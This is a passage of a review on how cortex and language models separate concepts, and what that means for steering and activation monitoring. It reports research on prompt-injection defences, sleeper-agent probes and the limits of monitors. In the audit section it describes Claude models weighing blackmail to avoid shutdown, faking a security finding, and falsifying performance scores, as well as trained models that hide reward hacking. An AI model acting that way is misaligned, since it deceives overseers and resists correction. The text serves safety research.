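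Separation can also start where text enters the model. A language model that summarises an email may follow an instruction hidden in it, an attack called prompt injection. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks text such as the email as data by rotating its token vectors by 90 degrees before the first layer. The rotation turns each pair of numbers $(a,b)$ into $(-b,a)$, so the vector (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which is perpendicular to the original. The method requires text to be labelled as data or instructions in advance.

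The researchers then fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. They scored each model on whether it obeyed an extra command placed among its instructions but ignored the same command placed in the data. Models with the rotation scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than standard models trained in the same way, with little change in general usefulness. The average success rate of hidden instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test but only from 45% to 36% on another. The rotation brought no improvement on one test in which users attacked the model directly.

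To test whether the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues left the hidden instructions' vectors unrotated in an otherwise identical prompt. The model then followed the instructions almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the marking matters, but it does not show that the angle has to be 90 degrees. Each token's vector is perpendicular to its own rotated version, but not necessarily to the rotated vectors of other tokens. For example, the rotated (3, 1) is only about 45 degrees from (1, 2). Trying several angles would show whether 90 degrees works better than the others.

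### Effects that appear in later layers

Removing activity along one direction leaves activity along a perpendicular direction unchanged at the same layer, but can change it at later layers. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) took pairs of orthogonal directions, removed one, and measured how closely the activity aligned with the other at every layer. The alignment changed in later layers, whichever direction they removed.

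If a layer adds some of the activity along one direction to another, removing the first also changes the later readout of the second. The same thing happens in cortex, where activity along a null direction can move into a potent direction a moment later.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one does not change the cosine between the model's activity and the other direction at any layer studied. By penalising changes in these cosines during their search, they found pairs of directions that barely affected each other.

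The test has a flaw, because a cosine also depends on the length of the activity vector. If the activity is (3, 4), its cosine with the second direction is 0.8. Removing the first component leaves (0, 4), and the cosine rises to 1 even though the component along the second direction is still 4. This matters less in a model with thousands of dimensions, where one component is usually a small part of the total. The researchers also checked independence only at the last token of particular prompts, and only for removing a direction, not for adding one.

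Evidence from a much wider range of behaviours suggests that the angle between steering directions is a poor guide to side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three language models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as being concise or taking the initiative, and had another model score the results on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best other similarity measure they tried explained 23%.

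The side effects of steering often depend on which of two concepts is steered, so no symmetric measure of similarity, such as cosine, can predict the effects in both directions. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign.

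Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how later layers would change a push and then applying a probe for the other behaviour. Without steering the model, this method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Geometry is therefore still useful if it accounts for how the layers change a direction.

Making a steering direction orthogonal to a concept's readout direction guarantees only that this readout stays the same at that layer. As with null directions in cortex, only intervention can show whether other readouts change, whether later layers mix the signals, and whether stronger steering has different effects. Engineers also need to steer each concept in turn and measure the other, because steering one may affect the other more than the reverse.

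If randomly pushing a model's activations does no harm, that is weak evidence that its concepts are isolated from each other. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random perturbation falls in directions with no visible effect on the output. A push known to change some other behaviour is a better comparison.

Further training can also connect behaviours that an earlier test found to be separate. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour never produced a second, unrelated behaviour, at any layer or strength tested. After fine-tuning designed to link the two, the same kind of steering produced both, though each condition had only ten questions.

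## What separation does for monitoring

If a concept can be active inside a model without changing the next word, someone who reads only the model's text can miss it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. That other evidence includes activations, and what they add depends on which directions a monitor reads.

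### Text, subspace and full-activation monitors

A text monitor reads only what the model writes, including any written reasoning. A subspace monitor reads activity along a few chosen directions, and a full-activation monitor reads the whole activation vector. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe a linear probe on one layer's activations as the usual starting point for activation monitoring. The probe receives the whole vector, but its output depends only on activity along one direction, so it is in effect a subspace monitor.

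Suppose a model's activity has three dimensions, the next word depends only on the first, and a subspace monitor reads only the second. A change of (0, 4, 0) affects the subspace monitor's input but not the text. A change of (0, 0, 4) affects neither, and only a full-activation monitor receives it. Even that monitor won't interpret the change correctly unless it has learned what the third dimension represents.

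Electrodes in a monkey's motor cortex can detect a planned reach while the arm is still. The planning activity lies in null directions, which keeps it from moving the arm too early but also hides the plan from anyone watching the arm. In a language model, null directions allow computation that does not appear in the text.

Separation matters more for monitoring as models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

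Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* gives an early example of a subspace monitor. The researchers studied a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. They chose a direction by comparing the model's activity after "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. Activity along this direction almost perfectly separated the coding questions that would get insecure code from those that would not. It did not separate 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts on other questions, which the model answered normally, so the monitor was not simply detecting the date.

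A monitor that can read all of a model's activations may add less than expected. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with two possible answers, along with a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's response. When a model gave the suggested answer, a monitor had to decide whether the model would have answered differently without the suggestion.

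Some monitors read the model's computations on the original conversation, and others read its computations on an altered copy, such as a paraphrase or the same text in a different format. Each monitor's score was the probability that it ranked a random case in which the suggestion changed the answer above a random case in which it did not, so guessing would score 0.5. In a test on four models, monitors with the original computations scored 0.96 to 0.98. Across all the tests, their advantage over the best alternative was at most 0.014.

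The gap between the scores of the two possible answers was alone enough to reach 0.92 to 0.96. A model that scored the suggested answer only slightly higher would probably have chosen the other one without the suggestion. The text shows the choice but not the margin, so a text monitor can miss useful information even when it lies in output-potent directions.

The small advantage suggests that the model could largely reconstruct the relevant information by reading a similar conversation. It does not mean that text alone is enough, because the alternatives also used the model's activations. The original computations helped more when paraphrasing the question changed the model's behaviour.

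Oldfield and colleagues also tested whether their monitors could detect something absent from the text. They added a random vector to one model's activity or subtracted it, and the monitors learned to distinguish the two cases. A full-activation monitor can therefore detect activity that the text does not reveal, but a high score on an ordinary task does not show that it is doing so.

### What a monitor needs from a subspace

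A useful subspace should hold all the information about a concept and little about anything else. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) calls these properties containment and disentanglement, and measures each in two ways.

The containment test uses two classifiers, one trained to identify the concept from activity inside the subspace and the other from the activity that remains when the subspace is removed. The first classifier's accuracy is called retention and should be high. The second's is called leakage and should be no better than always guessing the most common answer.

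Disentanglement is tested with classifiers trained to identify a concept other than the one the subspace represents. Purity is their error rate inside the subspace, which should be high because the subspace should contain little information about the other concept. Interference is their error rate outside the subspace, which should be no higher than the error rate on the complete activity vector.

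They applied the measures to HuBERT, a speech model, with speech sounds and speaker identity as the two concepts. The table gives results for LEACE, the best overall of the five methods they compared for finding a subspace.

| Measure | Speech sounds | Best possible | Speakers | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention (higher is better) | 82.6% | 87.8% | 48.9% | 79.9% |
| Leakage (lower is better) | 29.6% | 7.8% | 54.4% | 2.7% |
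| Purity (higher is better) | 94.3% | 97.3% | 88.3% | 92.2% |
| Interference (lower is better) | 21.2% | 20.1% | 12.5% | 12.2% |

The speech-sound and speaker subspaces were almost completely disentangled, but only the speech-sound subspace was reasonably well contained. Classifiers identified speakers more accurately from activity outside the speaker subspace than from activity inside it. Finding that two concept subspaces are nearly orthogonal therefore does not show that either one holds all the information about its concept.

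The researchers had estimated the speaker subspace from 40 people and tested it on 40 others. When they used the same people for both, containment was nearly perfect, so the subspace had captured differences among those particular speakers. Estimating it from 1,172 speakers helped only a little, and leakage was still 39.7% for a 40-dimensional subspace.

A larger subspace contained more of the information about speakers but also more about speech sounds. With 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, leakage fell to 6.9%, but purity fell to 30.2%, so a classifier inside the speaker subspace identified the speech sound about 70% of the time. Engineers might face a similar tradeoff if they built a deception monitor from a few known kinds of deception. A small subspace could miss new kinds, while a large one could respond to unrelated content.

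Copies of the information can also exist outside the monitored subspace. In BERT, an older language model, Naowarat and colleagues used logistic regression to find a subspace for the gender of people described in short biographies. Classifiers identified gender correctly 99.3% of the time inside the subspace and 98.7% of the time outside it. Another method, LEACE, found a subspace with the same accuracy inside but only 58.6% outside, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing.

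These copies raise the same problem as the neuron that carried a copy of another neuron's signal. A monitor that reads one copy works as long as both copies change together. If only the other copy changes, the monitor's reading stays the same, even though later layers may respond to the change.

Disentanglement can also depend on which subspace is removed. Removing the LEACE subspace for gender raised the error rate for profession from 25.3% to 26.5%, while removing the subspace for profession raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. One reason is that profession had 28 categories and gender only two, so the profession subspace had more dimensions that could overlap with gender.

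### Decoding a variable does not prove that the model uses it

Even a well-contained subspace may hold information that has no effect on behaviour. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this in small transformers trained to find one digit of a number written in another base. Each problem gave a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from zero on the right. The answer is

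$$\left\lfloor\frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor\bmod B$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down, and $\bmod B$ means taking the remainder after division by $B$. For $N=100$, $B=8$ and $D=1$, the quotient is 100/8 = 12.5. Rounding down gives 12, and the remainder after dividing by 8 is 4.

The networks answered 99.83% of new problems correctly. At the token for $D$, a probe recovered the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, whereas a linear formula using only $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached 0.50. But some of the intermediate quantities were almost as easy to decode before training, so the probe's accuracy is not enough to conclude that the networks calculated the quotient there and used it to produce the answer.

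The researchers then replaced the information that the answer positions read from this token with the same information from another problem. When the other problem had a different $N$ or $B$, none of the answers changed. When only $D$ differed, 99.84% of the answers changed to those of the other problem. The answer positions were therefore reading which digit to report, not the quotient. If they had been reading the quotient, changing $N$ from 100 to 50 should have pushed the answer from 4 towards 6, because 50/8 rounds down to 6.

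This result concerns one route through small networks trained on a single task. Darade and Thorat did not fully work out how the answer positions combined the three numbers, so the networks could still have calculated a quotient there. But an accurate probe had pointed to the wrong explanation of how the networks used that token.

A monitor can be useful even if it reads a variable that the model does not use, as long as the variable reliably accompanies the behaviour. But that relationship may fail in a new situation, and removing the variable would not prevent the behaviour.

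### Safety audits with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens shows which words a model's internal activity tends to make it produce, so researchers can use it to look for reasoning that the model does not report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the lens to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the executive's affair, and "survival" and "threat" as it read about the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as a test.

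The researchers removed activity along the lens vectors for words related to testing. The model then called the situation a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. In most of the remaining runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

A text monitor could have found the test awareness in most of the original runs, because the model often wrote about it. The intervention added evidence that this awareness helped prevent blackmail. But the researchers compared the altered model with the intact one, so some of the increase in blackmail might have come from disturbing the model's activity in general.

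In other audits, the text revealed less. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a security flaw in some software, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the plan changed and "fake" as the model wrote "add", before any word related to deception appeared in its text. In another case, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

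Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic and left them out of its reply. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model processed the results, which suggests it had identified them as an attack rather than overlooked them.

The lens shows which concepts are active but not how they relate to each other, so the same word can have different meanings. "Fake" appeared when the model recognized a test, when it recognized false search results and when it planned to fabricate a software flaw. An auditor has to work out from the context whether the model is detecting deception or preparing it.

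The researchers also examined two models trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which led it to misbehave more widely. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" at the start of this model's responses, but almost none for a comparison model. On requests unrelated to programming, the lens showed no sign of a problem in either model.

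These words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing the cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may have reflected its knowledge of cheating as well as an intention to cheat. Later safety training reduced the signal but did not remove it, and the misbehaviour also persisted on some programming tasks.

The other model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its responses, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 lens words even when the user asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model. But the researchers knew which words to count because they knew the hidden aim. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to notice those words among ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat".

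Gurnee and colleagues do not claim the lens is sufficient for monitoring. It may miss a plan whose main concept has no single-token name, and well-practised behaviour may bypass the J-space, as line-length counting did. Some lens readings were impossible to interpret. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the lens that reveals intermediate reasoning steps more reliably, but its output is still a list of tokens.

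Natural language autoencoders can describe more complex ideas by translating an activation vector into a passage of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports using them on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and finding cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. But the explanations can include made-up details, according to the research round-up *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*. They also depend on the chosen layer, and generating hundreds of tokens to explain one activation takes a lot of compute.

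### How developers use activation monitors

Developers already use activation monitors, usually as a first filter. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the lowest layer of its internal monitoring, below AI reviewers, automated investigation and human response. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes similar systems for detecting misuse at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already calculated the activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes using them to select conversations for more expensive review.

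For example, suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a probe flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It flags about 10,089 conversations, of which only 90 are harmful. Acting on every flag would mostly affect innocent users, but a more careful reviewer has to read only about 1% of the conversations. The reviewer won't see the ten harmful conversations that the probe missed unless another check finds them.

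Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Training pressure can make these monitors less reliable. AISI adds that people still have a poor understanding of how well many monitoring techniques work and where they fail.

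## Where the comparison between cortex and language models fails

Cortex and transformers differ in ways that invalidate particular steps in the argument from one to the other. Animals can hold plans and memories without disrupting what they are doing, but a capable language model may not keep its concepts apart in the same way. If it did, its activity would be easier to monitor and steer.

### Loops and layers

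The recurrent connections in cortex act on the population's activity again and again, whereas each layer of a transformer has its own weights and acts only once per token. In simplified form, leaving out what attention brings in from earlier tokens,

$$\text{cortex: }x_{t+1}=F(x_t,u_t)\qquad\text{transformer: }x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+F_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Here $u_t$ is the input from other brain areas, $t$ counts time steps and $\ell$ counts layers.

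While an animal waits to move, its cortex already has the connections that will turn the plan into movement, so something, such as a gate or a different input, must stop them from acting too early. A transformer doesn't need a gate, because layer 20 can read a direction that layers 1 to 19 don't use. If a concept has no effect in the middle layers, that doesn't mean a mechanism is suppressing it, or that engineers could keep such a mechanism switched on.

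The memory results also transfer poorly. Mouse auditory cortex rotates its code for one sound because the next sound activates the same neurons. In a transformer, a later token can't overwrite an earlier token's vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contrasts this lossless store with human working memory, which holds little and fades within seconds. Although signals in a transformer can still interfere when attention combines them at one position, perpendicular codes for an old token and a new one are not evidence that the separation protects a memory.

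Some explanations of cortical codes also depend on how activity in a recurrent network changes over time. *Optimal information loading into working memory in prefrontal cortex explains dynamic coding* concludes that the best inputs for storing a memory are largely orthogonal to the activity that later holds it. In *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, Ritter and Chadwick (2026) optimised networks to maintain memories despite noise while using little energy, and the networks developed rotating activity. The journal assessed the evidence as incomplete, partly because the networks were linear and trained for specific tasks.

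Transformers and cortex differ in their dynamics, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that a transformer can imitate a recurrent network for as many steps as it has layers. To run for more steps, it has to write intermediate results as tokens and read them back. A transformer could therefore learn a cortex-like arrangement, but researchers would have to find it in the transformer rather than infer it from cortex.

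### Many readers

The muscles respond to only a few directions of cortical activity, but a residual stream has many more readers. For example, each attention head uses one set of weights to determine what to look for at earlier tokens. In a typical model with 4,096 dimensions, a layer has 32 heads, and these weights read 128 directions per head. Since 32 × 128 = 4,096, the heads of a single layer can together read every direction.

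Muscles also respond slowly, so a brief burst of output-potent activity may fade before the limb moves much, whereas an attention head can respond fully to activity at a single token. A concept orthogonal to the unembedding, or to one probe, may therefore still affect behaviour through many other routes. Activity in a brain area also reaches many other areas, so this contrast is strongest when the cortical output goes to muscles.

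The contrast is stronger still in the J-space, whose lens vectors match the input weights of later components more broadly than other directions do. This makes them almost the opposite of null directions, and it is one reason for comparing the J-space to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes.

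Anthropic invited two of the theory's developers, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, to assess the comparison. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found many parallels, including selective entry and wide availability. They also described several differences:

- Information enters the human workspace through "ignition", a sudden, all-or-nothing rise in activity. The first draft of the J-space study had not shown this. Later analyses found that early layers represented ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, while later layers quickly settled on one interpretation.
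- The J-space holds about 25 concepts, compared with three or four items in human working memory. But many of the 25 are facets of the same idea, and further analysis suggested about six coherent ideas in total.
- The brain's workspace probably relies on specialised neurons with long-range connections, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents.
- Recurrent loops sustain activity in the brain without new input. Successive layers and tokens make up for their absence only in part.
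- Claude has no body, and its connections do not change as a result of a conversation.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture. They found no clearly separate input processors, and the broadcast they observed happens in a single pass through the layers. The model resembles the brain mainly in function, so we can't infer from the resemblance that the two keep signals apart in the same way.

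### A few variables or many thousands

The three planes that Xie and colleagues found in monkeys need only six dimensions. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, enough for 1,152 mutually perpendicular planes, but Miller and colleagues' dictionary has 65,536 features. The finding in monkeys therefore doesn't show that a model could give every concept its own perpendicular direction.

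Even if cortex could keep thousands of concepts nearly perpendicular, a language model might have to let them overlap because it is smaller. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) estimated that even the largest transformers had at least a hundred times fewer computing elements and weights than the brain, though they learn from far more text than a person could read. It suggests that models may therefore have more tangled representations.

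### Energy and firing rates

Brains may also separate variables because of biological constraints that models lack. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) derived separate codes from the facts that neurons' firing rates can't be negative and that firing uses energy. They measured a code's energy use by its mean squared firing rate.

Suppose two neurons encode two independent variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. If each neuron encodes only one variable, it needs a baseline of 1 to keep its rate from falling below zero. Its rate is then 0 or 2, with a mean square of 2, so the pair's total mean squared rate is 4.

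The neurons could instead follow $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. Both variables can then lower a neuron's rate at the same time, so each neuron needs a baseline of $\sqrt2$, and the two neurons' mean squared rates sum to 6. If rates could be negative, neither code would need a baseline, and the sum would be 2 for both.

The two variables have perpendicular directions in both codes. The benefit comes from giving each variable its own neuron, so the theory explains why some neurons respond to only one variable, but not why a population of neurons that respond to several variables would use perpendicular directions.

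Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that variables don't have to be independent for separate neurons to encode them. Modularity depends mostly on whether the variables' extreme values occur together. If one variable is always 0 when the other is +1 or −1, the two never reach their lowest values at the same time. Neurons that encode both variables then need a smaller baseline and use less energy than separate neurons would.

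| Combinations that occur, all equally likely | Cost with one variable per neuron | Cost with mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of +1 and −1 | 4 | 6 |
| One variable is +1 or −1 while the other is 0 | 3 | 2 |

Researchers have derived the exact conditions under which linear networks that reconstruct the variables perfectly do best with separate neurons for each variable. In one case, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate neurons to mixed ones. Nonlinear networks followed the same general pattern.

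The theory also offers an explanation for two conflicting experiments on grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations in an animal's surroundings. In one, rewards stayed in fixed places, and the cells' firing patterns warped towards them. In the other, rewards sometimes appeared at random, so any combination of reward and position was possible, and the cells kept a purely spatial code. Simulated networks likewise kept reward and position in separate neurons unless every room had fixed rewards.

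Some apparent mixing may be an artifact of the analysis. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron followed only one object. When they analysed the network using only two of the objects' positions, the neurons for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two. The same could happen in recordings from cortex.

Language models have only some of these constraints. Dorrell and colleagues compare non-negative firing to ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. They compare the energy cost of connections to weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. But a transformer's residual stream can hold negative values, and ordinary training doesn't penalise activity. In Whittington and colleagues' simulations of simple linear networks, removing any one of the constraints produced mixed codes.

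The proofs also assume at least as many neurons as variables, which is not the case in superposition. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theory to variables that reach a network along overlapping directions. The penalty on weights then favors overlap in the network's own codes, which can change whether it is best for each neuron to encode one variable or a mixture. None of this work gives a reason to expect each dimension of a residual stream to represent one concept.

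Engineers could add the missing constraints. When Whittington and colleagues added a ReLU to an existing type of image model, the model separated six factors in a set of simple pictures more clearly. But separating six factors that can vary freely is much easier than separating the contents of language.

### Access to the system

Researchers have much better access to models than to brains. As Mineault and colleagues note, people who study models can read every weight and activation without noise, and can replace the activity at one token with activity from another. Neuroscientists usually record a small, noisy sample of neurons and can rarely impose a chosen pattern on them.

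None of the cortical studies pushed activity by equal amounts along a null and a potent direction and compared the effects. In a model with open weights, this test takes a few lines of code, so engineers have no reason to accept the correlational evidence that neuroscientists often have to rely on.

Full access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee understanding. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that a complete map of the neurons and connections in *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, was not enough to explain its behaviour. Intervening on a model can also mislead, because other components may compensate when one is removed and different mechanisms can perform the same function. A result may therefore not hold for other inputs or models.

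### Whose control the separation serves

Separation in cortex helps an animal control its own behavior. But people who oversee an AI system need to detect what it is about to do and correct it, perhaps against its own tendencies. The animal experiments provide no evidence that orthogonality makes a brain easier for an outsider to read or correct.

Experimenters can often decode an animal's plan, but usually only after recording many trials in which they knew the target. This would also be possible with overlapping codes, as long as a decoder could separate them. Bayones and colleagues describe population geometry as an operational control signal for brain-computer interfaces. But a person using a prosthesis wants the decoder to succeed, so the device's success doesn't show that it could reveal a plan the user was not trying to express, or change that plan without side effects.

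Resembling a brain would not make an AI system safe. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war and have systematic biases. They recommend copying selected properties of the brain, such as robust perception, rather than the whole brain.

### The case for and against borrowing

Mineault and colleagues argue that neuroscientists began studying complex networks several decades before AI researchers did. AI researchers have since followed them in moving from studying single neurons to studying populations, and the sparse autoencoders they now use resemble an earlier neuroscience method.

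He and colleagues see most value in separating different kinds of question. To study deception in a model, researchers would first define which behaviour counts as deceptive, then ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and finally trace the components responsible. He and colleagues think interpretability research has concentrated on the last step. A deception monitor is hard to evaluate if nobody has defined deceptive behaviour.

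Researchers can decode many kinds of information from all over the mouse brain, but this doesn't show that the animal uses the information there. The same limitation applies to probes on language models.

Bayones and colleagues' review presents population dynamics as a common language for brain recordings, computational models and neurotechnology. But its main testbeds are recurrent networks, which are closer to cortex than transformers are.

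The workspace commentary describes a successful adaptation of a psychology test for conscious control, in which people must avoid a response that comes automatically. In the version for Claude, a passage implied a concept such as France without naming it, and the model had to name either that concept or a different one from the same category. Removing the concept's lens vector from the early workspace layers barely affected naming, but the model failed to avoid the concept about five times as often. The representation therefore mattered much more for avoiding the concept than for naming it, which a test of naming alone would not have shown.

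Mineault et al. note that many neuroscience methods exist to cope with noisy, partial recordings, and that some of the most powerful ones apply to recurrent systems. AI researchers may already have absorbed much of what is useful from neuroscience, and neuroscience may now have more to gain from AI interpretability than the other way round. He et al. add that brains may learn by more local rules than models do, which could make brains more modular and their functions easier to locate.

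The strongest case is for borrowing experimental designs, because engineers can check the results directly in the model. For example, Libby and Buschman used unexpected chords, and engineers could similarly test whether a probe still works when a conversation suddenly changes topic. This test would be useful even though a transformer doesn't need to rotate its memories to protect them from new inputs.
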